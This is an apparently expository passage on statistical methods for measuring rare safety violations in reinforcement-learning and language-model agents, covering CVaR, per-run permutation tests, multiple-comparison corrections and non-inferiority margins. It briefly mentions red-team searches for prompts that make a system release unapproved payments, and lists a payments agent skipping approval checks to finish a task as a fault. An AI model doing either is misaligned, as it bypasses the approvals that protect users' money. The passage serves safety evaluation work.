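Many teams look for violations deliberately, by writing hostile prompts or running a program that keeps changing the situation until the system fails. Finding one violation proves that it is possible, which may be enough reason to delay a release, but doesn't show how often it will happen. Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes the system release an unapproved payment every time. That prompt adds 0.1 percentage points to the violation rate if it appears in one of every 1,000 rollouts, but almost nothing if it appears in one of every billion.

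An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret because, as Jones and colleagues point out, a search can explore the wrong kind of attack or stop before it finds the worst case. The cross-entropy method is also a search, but it records the probability of drawing each case, so the weights can correct for the selection. Someone who searches for failures by trial and error usually can't supply those probabilities, but the failures they find are still useful for designing a proposal distribution that covers more kinds of violation.

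### One trained system at a time

All of these methods estimate the risk of one trained system, and none reduces the variation between training runs. In the ALE study, the failure rate on the file conversion task was 0.43% after one fine-tuning run and 0.81% after another, at the same training step, so a claim about a training method needs a separate estimate for each of many runs. Models trained separately on the same data can also fail on different prompts. A proposal that suits one run may therefore miss the failures of the next, and the team may have to repeat the search for dangerous cases for each run.

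## Describing how severe the violations were

A violation rate gives every violation the same weight. Suppose two warehouse robots each hit a person in four of 10,000 episodes, one at 0.2 and the other at 2 metres per second. Their violation rates are equal, but the second robot is much more likely to injure someone. Separate counts for each severity grade would show this difference. When severity is a number, such as an episode's cost, researchers also need a summary of the worst episodes or the worst training runs.

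### The average of the worst episodes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ (from 1 − α to 1) F⁻¹(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. To estimate it from 100 episodes at α = 0.1, a team sorts the costs and averages the ten highest. In Tetteh and Fleming's example from the first section, where one episode in ten costs 100 and the rest cost nothing, the CVaR is 100, ten times the mean.

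Costs are never negative, so the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the overall mean. It reaches that limit when all other episodes have zero cost, and CVaR then adds no information beyond the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that CVaR moves exactly with the mean when bad outcomes are rarer than the tail fraction. For example, if 0.4% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have zero cost, the mean is 0.4 and the CVaR of the worst tenth is 4. The CVaR of the worst 0.1% is 100, which shows how severe the violations are. To measure the severity of rare violations, the tail fraction therefore has to be smaller than the violation rate.

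### Tails on navigation and locomotion tasks

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, but not every algorithm on every task. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and called a policy tail-safe if the CVaR over its worst tenth of episodes was within the budget of 25. The table shows averages over training runs.

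| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR, worst tenth | CVaR ÷ budget | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
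| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

None of the nine combinations is tail-safe, but eight also exceed the budget on mean cost, so a table of means would have shown those failures too. Only CPO passes on the mean and fails on the tail, and its worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 73% of its total cost. A second experiment adds two similar cases on the PointPush1 task, where methods with mean costs of 20 and 8 had tail costs of 204 and 76, respectively. The evidence that a method can have a good mean and a bad tail in navigation therefore comes from three combinations of method and task, with three training runs each. The highest ratio in the table, 18.2, comes from a single run.

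Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints in navigation, including penalties based on CVaR itself, but none solved the problem. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail stayed above about 130.

Results were better on locomotion tasks with a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method that penalises predicted tail cost, was tail-safe with every seed on three tasks. On the fourth, it was tail-safe with four of five seeds, and the remaining seed had a tail of 28.3. A version that penalised only the mean cost was also tail-safe on both tasks where it was tested, so penalising the tail was not essential. The paper suggests that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. On PointButton1, such episodes made up only 7% of OQ-SAC's evaluation. However, every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task,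 so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

The share of episodes within budget can also be misleading. In a test with one seed, a policy trained with one hazard on the map stayed within budget in 90% of episodes and had a tail of 40.9. A policy trained with two hazards stayed within budget in 94% but had a tail of 116.2. The six episodes in which it went over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177.

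### Averaging the tails or pooling the episodes

With several training runs, a team can calculate CVaR for each run and average the values, as Tetteh and Fleming did, or pool all the episodes and calculate it once. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one run has 100 episodes with zero cost, and another has 80 with zero cost and 20 with a cost of 100. The CVaRs of their worst tenths are 0 and 100, which average 50. The worst tenth of the pooled episodes is the 20 with a cost of 100, so the pooled CVaR is 100.

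The pooled figure suits a fleet in which each robot has a separately trained controller. It gives the average cost of the worst tenth of the fleet's episodes. The average of 50 is the expected tail cost for a customer who receives one of the two systems at random. But the system they receive will have a tail cost of either 0 or 100, so the two separate values are more useful than their average.

When runs have equal numbers of episodes, the average of the per-run tails never exceeds the pooled tail. Pooling takes the worst tenth of all episodes, whereas the per-run calculation takes a tenth from every run, including the clean ones. The choice of calculation can make one method look safer than another. In the table, each severe violation by methods A and B has a severity of 100, and every other episode has a severity of 0.

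| Tail fraction | A, average of ten runs | B, average of ten runs | A and B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst 1% | 11 | 40 | 40 |
| Worst 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 100 |

With a tail fraction of 1%, A's averaged tail is about a quarter of B's, although each method had 40 violations. The worst 1% of A's bad run contains only ten episodes, so 29 of its 39 violations don't affect the result.

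Averaging tails across seeds can also hide a failed run. PPO-Lagrangian's tail on the Hopper locomotion task averaged 18, which is within the budget, but at least one of its three seeds exceeded the budget. Tetteh and Fleming avoid this error by calling a method safe only if every seed is safe.

### Small samples and the largest violation

A CVaR estimate uses only the episodes in the tail, so it is much less precise than the total number of episodes suggests. For costs with a known maximum, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an error bound that depends on αn, the expected number of tail episodes. Similar precision therefore takes about ten times as many episodes for the worst hundredth as for the worst tenth. For costs without a known maximum, *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives an error bound for quantiles without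 restricting the distribution's tail, but its bound for CVaR requires extreme values to be very rare.

Suppose that one episode in 100 has a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of 0. The true CVaR of the worst tenth is 50. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no costly episode, which gives an estimate of 0, a 37% chance of including one, which gives 50, and a 26% chance of including two or more, which gives at least 100. These errors balance out on average for the worst tenth, but for smaller tail fractions the estimate is too low on average. The true CVaR of the worst hundredth is 500, while the estimate is the cost of the single worst episode, which averages 317.

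Running additional complete episodes is an inefficient way to fix this, because few of them reach the states that lead to the worst outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* proposes concentrating samples on individual decisions whose outcomes vary widely and have a large effect on the estimated tail.

The largest violation is easy to understand, but it depends on how many episodes the team ran. Adding episodes can raise the maximum but never lower it. If two identical systems have continuously varying costs, and one is tested for 10,000 episodes and the other for 1,000, the system with more episodes will have the larger maximum 91% of the time. Yun and colleagues avoided this bias by testing every method for 10,000 episodes. When the numbers of episodes differ, researchers can instead compare how often violations exceeded a fixed size.

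Reporting the frequency and size of violations together also helps. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cost, violation rate and excess cost for each environment. In one environment, two methods had the same violation rate (0.137) but different excess costs (4.43 and 3.88).

### Why the interquartile mean hides a bad run

The interquartile mean became popular as a summary of reward. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples to see how much published results could depend on luck. Researchers usually compared algorithms by their mean or median score across games. A few games can dominate the mean. On James Bond, for example, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50, where an average human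 scores 1. The median avoids this problem, but it was still very uncertain with 50 runs, and scores of zero on nearly half the games would not change it.

The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of runs, so it is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. It also gives much narrower confidence intervals than the median. These are good properties for summarizing reward, because one very high score is little evidence of how well an algorithm usually performs.

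For rare violations, the most extreme run may be the most important result. With ten runs, the interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest. Method A's remaining six runs have no severe violations, so it scores zero. Method B's have 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so it scores 4 per 1,000 episodes. A looks perfectly safe, but it would still score zero if its worst run had severe violations in all 1,000 episodes. A 95% bootstrap interval for A would give some warning, since it runs from 0 to about 6.7 per 1,000, but a reader who looks only at the ranking would miss it.

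When researchers combine runs from several tasks, the interquartile mean can exclude whole tasks. With eight tasks and the same number of runs on each, the discarded top quarter could consist of every run on the two most dangerous tasks.

*SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains simulated robots with recovery interventions, reports the interquartile mean of total falls over ten seeds, so the two runs with the most falls don't count towards a method's score. Another chart shows the average number of falls before a method reaches a target reward. It includes only the runs that reached the target and labels each result with how many did. Readers need this count because the runs that missed the target may also have fallen the most. On the HalfCheetah robot, only three of SafeExplorer's ten runs reached the target.

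Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a chart that is much better suited to violations, which shows the share of runs above each possible score. For A, 20% of runs have at least one severe violation and 10% have 39. For B, every run has at least one and none has more than seven. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the results of every run, which would let readers calculate any summary they need.

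### Risk across training runs

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies CVaR to runs as well as episodes. Its "risk across runs" is the average final performance of the worst training runs, and its "risk across rollouts" is the average performance of one finished policy in its worst episodes. Risk across runs clearly separates the two methods when applied to violation rates, with a rate of 3.9% for the worst tenth of A's runs and 0.7% for the worst tenth of B's. With only ten runs, though, the worst tenth is a single run, so another ten seeds might give a very different figure.

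In one study, researchers trained each of five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robots and ran each final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies, which shows that a high median is weak evidence of reliability. These results concern reward, so they don't show that SAC and TD3 are less safe.

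Two details of the method need changing for violations. Chan and colleagues divide their measures for finished policies by the median performance, which is impossible for A because its median violation count is zero. They also measure the spread between runs with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is 0 for A and 2 for B, so A looks more consistent. Because the interquartile range cuts off the tails, they pair it with CVaR. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses the interquartile range across runs, and says a low value means fewer training runs are needed to find the best agents. That may be true for reward, but a low value is no reason to train fewer systems when looking for a rare fault.

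### Severity scores for language-model agents

Violations by language-model agents often have no natural unit of measurement, so some evaluators assign weights to severity grades. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, lists the rarity of severity-weighted scoring among the field's limitations.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. A judge model looked for violations in the logs. Two scores summarise the results:

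compliance = share of tasks without a violation

harm = 1 − average weight of the worst violation in each violating task

The weights are 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A higher score is better for both measures. Multiplying the frequency of violations by their average weight gives a combined safety score:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm).

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that including safety in the average would hide rare, severe failures, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They prefer to treat safety as a separate, hard constraint.

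Their reasoning is sound, but the combined safety score has the same weakness. That agent would score 0.99, and so would an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. The separate compliance and harm scores distinguish them (0.99 and 0 for the first agent, 0.96 and 0.75 for the second).

The newest leading models had far fewer violations than older ones. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists compliance scores from 0.67 to 0.99 and combined safety scores from 0.77 to 1.00. The agents ranked fifth and eleventh for reliability both have a safety score of 0.98 and nearly the same compliance, at 0.96 and 0.97. But their harm scores, where higher means less severe, are 0.71 and 0.44, so the eleventh agent's average violation was about twice as severe.

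The best harm score in the tracker is 0.88, but the lowest weight in the formula is 0.25, so an agent with any violations should score at most 0.75. The tracker may have averaged the two benchmarks and given a perfect score to one without violations, since the average of 0.75 and 1 is 0.875. Reporting the number of violations at each grade would avoid this problem.

The weights also depend on how the judge's scores are converted into grades. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe scores of 6 to 8, which include exposing personal data, as high severity. But the conversion treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so exposing personal data gets a weight of 0.5, half the weight of destroying data. That may be reasonable, but readers need to know about it to interpret the harm score.

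Other benchmarks combine safety and success into one score. *AgentCanary* (2026) adds scores for safe outcomes, awareness of risk and usefulness, with the largest weight on safe outcomes, so a very useful agent can make up for some unsafe behaviour. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) instead multiplies task completion by a severity-weighted safety score, so a run needs both to score well. This is better than adding, but a reader who sees only the final score still can't tell a safe agent that often fails from a capable one that breaks rules.

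CVaR also works for language models if the evaluator has a numerical measure of harm. *SHARP* (2026) scored responses for social harms such as bias and misinformation, then averaged the scores for the worst 5% of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.69 on the paper's risk scale, while DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral-Large scored 5.73 and 5.99. *SHARP* found that averages over all prompts missed large differences like these.

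### When the mean cost is the right measure

One argument for using mean cost is that the constrained problem itself limits expected cost. CPO was designed to keep the mean within 25, and its average of 19 on PointGoal1 meets that limit. Failing it because its worst tenth averages 139 would hold it to a requirement it was never trained to meet. The limit of 25 is also somewhat arbitrary for a tail, since researchers chose it for the mean.

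This is a good objection to the claim that CPO failed at its assigned problem. It also holds whenever only the total matters. If cost measures battery use or wear on a cheap part, ten episodes with a cost of 100 are as bad as 100 episodes with a cost of 10. The same is true of small, reversible payment errors at a company that handles millions of payments, because the losses add up and the company can absorb them. In such cases the mean is easier to estimate than the tail, and a method with a lower mean is better even if its worst episodes are worse.

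The objection fails when harm is not proportional to measured cost. The same number of unsafe steps can cause very different amounts of damage, as in the earlier comparison of systems C and D. A low average also doesn't help the person who is hit. If a company copies one controller into every robot, the average over training runs includes systems that the company will never use.

A team could instead change the cost scale, giving a fatal collision a cost of a million and a light touch a cost of 1. The mean would then reflect severity and be the right measure, but it would be as hard to estimate as the tail. If fatal collisions happened in one of every 100,000 episodes, they would add 10 to the true mean, but a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 99% chance of missing them.

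## Comparing methods when violations are few and constraints are many

Most safety papers compare a new method with several others. When violations are few, the comparison can easily miss a real difference in safety. Testing many constraints can also easily produce false differences, and correcting for them makes real differences even harder to detect.

### Five violations against none

Suppose controller G has severe violations in five of 1,000 episodes and controller H has none in 1,000. The usual test for such small counts is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of five violations as given and calculates how often chance would divide them so unevenly. If the controllers were equally safe, each violation would be equally likely to come from either one, so the chance that all five come from the same controller would be about 2 × (1/2)⁵. The exact p-value is 0.062, just above the usual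 threshold of 0.05.

A paper could therefore report no significant difference, but this would be weak evidence that G is as safe as H. At this sample size, if H has no violations, G must have at least six for the difference to be significant. If G's true violation rate is 0.5% and H never commits a violation, 62% of such studies would miss the difference because G would have fewer than six violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, a team needs about 12,000 independent episodes per controller.

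An interval is more informative than a significance verdict because it shows how large the difference could plausibly be. The Newcombe-Wilson interval, which combines a Wilson interval for each rate, puts G's excess between 0.02 and 1.2 percentage points. It just excludes zero even though Fisher's test shows no significant difference, because Fisher's test is stricter with small counts. G may therefore cause one extra severe violation in every 100 episodes, which readers could not tell from "no significant difference" alone.

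*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a language-model study, had the same difficulty. It tested whether four models give better answers when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. Human raters also checked 360 responses for serious safety failures. They found failures in six of 72 responses when the model received the description plus instructions on how to adapt to it, and in one of 72 when it received neither. The difference is 6.9 percentage points (interval −0.6 to 15.7, Fisher p = 0.116).

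If the true rates equaled the observed rates, a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 175 responses per condition. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues rightly call the result hypothesis-generating, claiming neither that the instructions cause harm nor that they are safe. Eight of the study's 13 failures came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the responses are not fully independent.

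### Testing runs instead of episodes

Assuming that episodes are independent is much worse when comparing training methods. Suppose a team trains three systems with method J and three with method K, and tests each in 1,000 episodes. J's runs have 0, 0 and 15 severe violations, and K's have none. Fisher's test on the pooled episodes gives a p-value of 0.00006. But only one of the six runs had any violations, and if the methods were equally safe, that run had an even chance of being one of J's, so the data provide almost no evidence that J is worse.

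A permutation test avoids this mistake by treating the training run as the unit:

1. Calculate one number for each run, such as its violation rate.
2. Calculate the difference between the two methods' averages.
3. Reassign the runs to the two methods in every possible way, and calculate the difference each time.
4. The p-value is the share of reassignments with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

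For J and K, all 20 reassignments give a difference of the same size, so the p-value is 1. The test makes no assumption about how violation rates vary between runs, but the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be.

| Runs per method | Possible reassignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

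With three runs per method, no result can be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, however bad one method is.

The result also depends on which number the team calculates for each run. For methods A and B, a permutation test on the violation rates gives a p-value of 1, but Fisher's exact test on the number of runs with any severe violation (two for A, ten for B) gives 0.0007 in A's favour. This is another reason to preregister the primary outcome.

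### Safer driving, partly by standing still

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, give enough detail to compare the two kinds of test on real data. They trained simulated cars and other vehicles using PPO-Lagrangian, with and without a small added reward for scenes that resemble descriptions of safe driving. They measured the resemblance with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, which is four times the budget of 25.

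| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Driving, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Driving, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

In the hard setting, which has the most traffic and the largest maps, Fisher's test on the 1,000 pooled episodes would give a p-value of about 0.00001, while Welch's t-test on the 20 training runs gives about 0.03. In the easy setting, the pooled test gives about 0.0002, while a permutation test on the six training runs gives 0.20. The three runs without CLIP had catastrophe rates of 10%, 12% and 20%, and the three with it had 20%, 28% and 50%. Four of the 20 ways to reassign the six runs give a difference at least that large.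 The interval in the table still excludes zero because it comes from a bootstrap over three runs, which is too few. Tetteh and Fleming say that the easy setting has too few runs for an exact test to reach significance.

Some of the improvement in the hard setting may come from cars that barely drove. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The paper reports that these passive episodes were concentrated in two training runs. But 28.6% of 500 episodes is 143, and two runs contain only 100, so at least 43 came from other runs. Dropping the two safest runs would raise the catastrophe rate to only 22%, still well below 31.6%, but it would not remove all the passive episodes.

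A second set of five runs with the same settings had a catastrophe rate of 27.6% in the hard setting, 8.2 percentage points higher than the first set. Pooling both sets gives 22.1%, which would reduce the benefit from 12.2 points to 9.5. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but can't estimate its size precisely.

The choice of baseline mattered even more on a racing task. The CLIP method's catastrophe rate was 8.0%, which was 5.5 points higher than PPO-Lagrangian with matching training settings (two runs) and 10.3 points lower than PPO-Lagrangian with different settings (three runs). No policy completed the first stage of the route, so the paper draws no conclusion about safety from this task.

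### 240 tests and 12 false alarms

Suppose a benchmark has eight tasks with five constraints each, and a paper compares its new method with six rivals. That makes 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 tests. If all the methods were equally safe and each test had a 5% false alarm rate, about 12 tests would be significant by chance. If the paper reported the three most striking differences, all three could be due to chance. Publishing intervals instead of p-values doesn't solve this. Mehrotra and Heyse (2004) point out in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* that a reader who picks out the intervals that exclude zero will get the same excess of false positives.

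The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, to at most 5%. The Holm method gives the same guarantee and is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/240, the next with 0.05/239, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. In the PresenceBench study, the Holm correction raised the p-value of 0.116 to 0.579. In the driving study, even the hard setting's p-value of 0.03 would fail a Bonferroni correction for the four settings, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

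The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the results that a procedure flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

It then flags the k smallest. If it flags 20 differences, about one is likely to be false, which is acceptable if each flagged difference leads only to a closer look.

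These corrections can make real harms almost impossible to detect. With 1,000 episodes per controller and a threshold of 0.0002, a difference is significant under Fisher's test only if one controller has at least 14 violations and the other has none, compared with six against none without correction. For controller G, the chance of a significant result falls from 38% to less than 0.1%. If the team tests runs instead of episodes, it needs at least eight runs per method for any permutation test to reach significance.

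Strict correction for multiple tests makes sense in drug trials because a false positive could put a useless drug on the market. In a safety comparison, a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed harm may reach users. A team can at least avoid correcting for tests that could never raise a false alarm. With equal numbers of episodes, Fisher's test cannot reach 0.05 if the two methods have fewer than six violations in total. Leaving out those comparisons doesn't bias the rest, because the choice depends only on the total number of violations, not on which method had them.

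### BCPPO and its 30 comparisons

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compares its method with six others on five tasks, using five seeds per method on each task. BCPPO trains five networks to predict future cost and discourages actions on which their predictions disagree. The paper measures return and tail cost (the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes). Each policy was evaluated on 20 episodes, so its tail cost is the cost of its worst episode. For 18 of the 175 trained policies, the mean cost was within the budget but the tail cost exceeded it.

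No competing method had both a higher mean return and a lower mean tail cost than BCPPO on any task. BCPPO was at least as good on both measures in 13 of the 30 comparisons. But the 95% intervals favoured it on both in only three, and Hou and colleagues note that they did not correct these intervals for multiple comparisons.

A method would seldom beat an equally good one on both return and tail cost by chance. If the two measures varied independently, 30 such comparisons would produce fewer than 0.1 wins on both, on average, even if the intervals missed the true value twice as often as they should. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern, because two of the three clear wins were over WCSAC, which the researchers had reimplemented themselves and which had a negative average return on both tasks.

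One of BCPPO's averages also seems to come mostly from a single bad run. On a navigation task, BCPPO's mean tail cost over five runs was 0.173 with a standard deviation of 0.361, which means one run had a tail cost of about 0.8 and the other four had almost none.

### What trial statisticians do

A large drug trial can record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, most of which nobody predicted. Regulators have given differing advice on whether to correct for testing so many. According to *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, the international guideline on trial statistics describes adjustment as useful, even though missed harms are the greater concern. A European Medicines Agency paper describes adjustment as counterproductive when tests serve only to flag events for further study.

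de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, describe a practical division into three tiers. Investigators name the first tier of events in advance and can test them formally. The second contains other events that the trial records routinely, and the third contains rare events that experts examine one by one. For a benchmark, the first tier might be two or three severe violations. The report can give counts and intervals for every constraint, use grouped methods to flag constraints in the second tier, and describe each very rare violation individually.

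*Detection of Safety Signals in Randomised Controlled Trials* (Carragher, 2017) shows why statisticians wanted grouped methods. In a breast cancer trial, 210 patients took two drugs and 191 took only one of them. Doctors recorded 497 kinds of adverse event, which a medical dictionary sorts into 23 organ classes. Fisher's test found significant differences for ten events, all more common with the extra drug. Only diarrhoea and rash remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, and Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would flag the same two. Part of the problem was that 326 of the events affected no more than 1% of patients in either group, so they added tests but little information.

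Muscle spasms, joint pain and back pain were among the ten, with p-values between 0.035 and 0.047, but none was significant after correction. However, 91 of the 210 patients on both drugs had at least one muscle or bone problem, compared with 53 of the 191 on one drug. The p-value for the whole class was 0.001, which was still significant after correction for 23 classes. A drug that harms an organ system will often cause several related events, so together they can be much stronger evidence than any one of them.

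Grouping events can also hide an effect. Rash had a p-value of 0.000003, but the class of all skin problems had a p-value of 0.08, because most patients in both groups had some kind of skin problem. Two better approaches therefore use the event classes but still assess each event separately.

### The double false discovery rate

Mehrotra and Heyse proposed applying false discovery rate control both to the groups and to the events within them. The documentation of JMP, a statistics program, explains that their original version needed simulations, and that Mehrotra later refined it with Adewale so that three adjustments are enough:

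1. Adjust the p-values within each group with Benjamini-Hochberg, and let the smallest adjusted value represent the group.
2. Adjust these representative values across the groups, and keep the groups that are still below the threshold.
3. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to all the events in the remaining groups, and flag those that pass.

Suppose a team compares its method with one rival on eight tasks and five constraints, which makes 40 tests. Four collision tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015 and 0.02, one speeding test has a p-value of 0.008, and the other 35 p-values are above 0.2. Ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg flags only the collision test with a p-value of 0.001.

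The double method treats each constraint as a group of eight tests. In the first step, the smallest adjusted p-value is 0.008 for collisions and 0.064 for speeding. The second step adjusts for the five groups, which raises these to 0.04 and 0.16, so only collisions advance to the third step. That step corrects for eight tests instead of 40 and flags all four collision results. The speeding result has the same unadjusted p-value as the second collision result, but it isn't flagged because no other speeding test has a low p-value.

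### Berry and Berry's hierarchical model

*Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of methods for trials, credits Berry and Berry with the first Bayesian model of this kind. For each event, let c be its rate in the control group and t its rate in the treated group. The model writes

log[t/(1 − t)] = log[c/(1 − c)] + θ,

so θ is 0 if the drug has no effect on that event. It has three levels. The values of θ within a body system come from a shared distribution, the averages of the body systems come from another, and the parameters of that distribution have priors of their own. Fitting all the levels together pulls each event's estimate towards those of related events.

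A simplified version shows how strong the pull can be. If an event's own data give an estimate y with standard error s, and effects in its group have mean μ and standard deviation τ, the combined estimate is

θ = (y/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).

Suppose y is 2, s is 1 and τ is 0.5. On its own, y seems to show that the drug multiplies the odds of the event by 7.4, but this is very uncertain. If the group's average effect, μ, is 0, the combined estimate is 0.4, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If μ is 1.5, the combined estimate is 1.6, which multiplies the odds by 5. The full model estimates μ and τ from the data and calculates the probability that the drug raises the rate of each event. The investigators flag events for which this probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

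Both methods are more likely to miss a harm that affects only one event in its group. This is a serious drawback for severe violations, because one broken constraint can make a system unacceptable. A team should therefore put the most severe violations in the first tier and test them without grouping. de Abreu Nunes and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version in which investigators can give missed severe events more weight than false alarms.

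Their review found 18 grouped methods but little sign that trials use them. Only the inventors had tested the performance of most of the newer ones. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which describes a European system for monitoring drugs in pregnancy, considers the methods about equally good and favours the double false discovery rate for its simplicity. It places more importance on the next step, expert review of the flagged events.

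### Groups for constraints

The equivalent of a body system is a set of constraints that one fault would probably break together. The simplest group is the same constraint on different tasks, as in the collision example. A team can also group related constraints:

| System | Group | Constraints | Fault they might share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | People | Passing too close, touching, pinning | Detecting people late |
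| Warehouse robot | Motion | Speed, acceleration, motor temperature | Overly aggressive control |
| Payments assistant | Approval | Missing signature, expired approval, amount over limit | Skipping checks to finish a task |
| Payments assistant | Records | Deleting, overwriting or exposing files | Using tools carelessly |

Severity is a poor basis for grouping constraints because a fatal collision and a leaked customer database, though both are severe, are unlikely to have the same cause. The team needs to choose the groups before the runs, since moving one constraint to another group afterwards can change which results pass.

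Constraints in a group can also overlap. A robot that touches a person has first come too close, so one event breaks two constraints and provides less evidence than two separate events. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid with any overlap, while Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to be valid only when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. None of these procedures corrects for clustering within training runs, so their input p-values must come from tests that treat the run as the unit of analysis.

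### Showing that a method is not much worse

Developers often want to show that a faster or more capable system is still as safe as the old one. A non-significant difference cannot show this, because a small enough study will always produce one. A non-inferiority test instead requires the team to show that the new system is not unacceptably worse. The team first states a margin, the largest excess violation rate it would accept, and then claims non-inferiority only if the 95% upper bound on the excess is below that margin.

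Suppose the old method is B, whose ten runs had between one and seven severe violations per 1,000 episodes, with a mean of 4. The team sets a margin of 2 per 1,000, or 0.2 percentage points. A new method's ten runs have 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, with a mean of 4.4. The excess is 0.4 per 1,000. The sample variances are 3.33 and 2.27, so the standard error of the difference is

√[(3.33 + 2.27)/10] = 0.75.

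For a one-sided 95% bound, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 1.74. The upper bound is 0.4 + 1.74 × 0.75, or 1.7 per 1,000. This is below 2, so the new method passes.

Method A fails the same test, even though its mean is also 4 per 1,000 and so its excess over B is zero. Its one bad run raises the standard error to 3.9, and the upper bound is 7.2 per 1,000. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference between A and B, which a careless reader might have taken to mean that they were equally safe.

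The new method's pass applies only to its average violation rate, and the t-interval used to judge it is unreliable when bad runs are rare. The team should therefore also report the upper bound on the share of bad runs, which is 26% when none of ten runs is bad.

The margin has to reflect how much harm is acceptable, not how many episodes the team can run. If a fleet completes 10,000 episodes a day, a margin of 0.2 percentage points allows up to 20 extra severe violations daily. Few companies would accept that if a severe violation meant injuring someone. But smaller margins require more episodes. When both systems have a true rate of 0.4%, an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.2 points requires about 12,300 independent episodes per system. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

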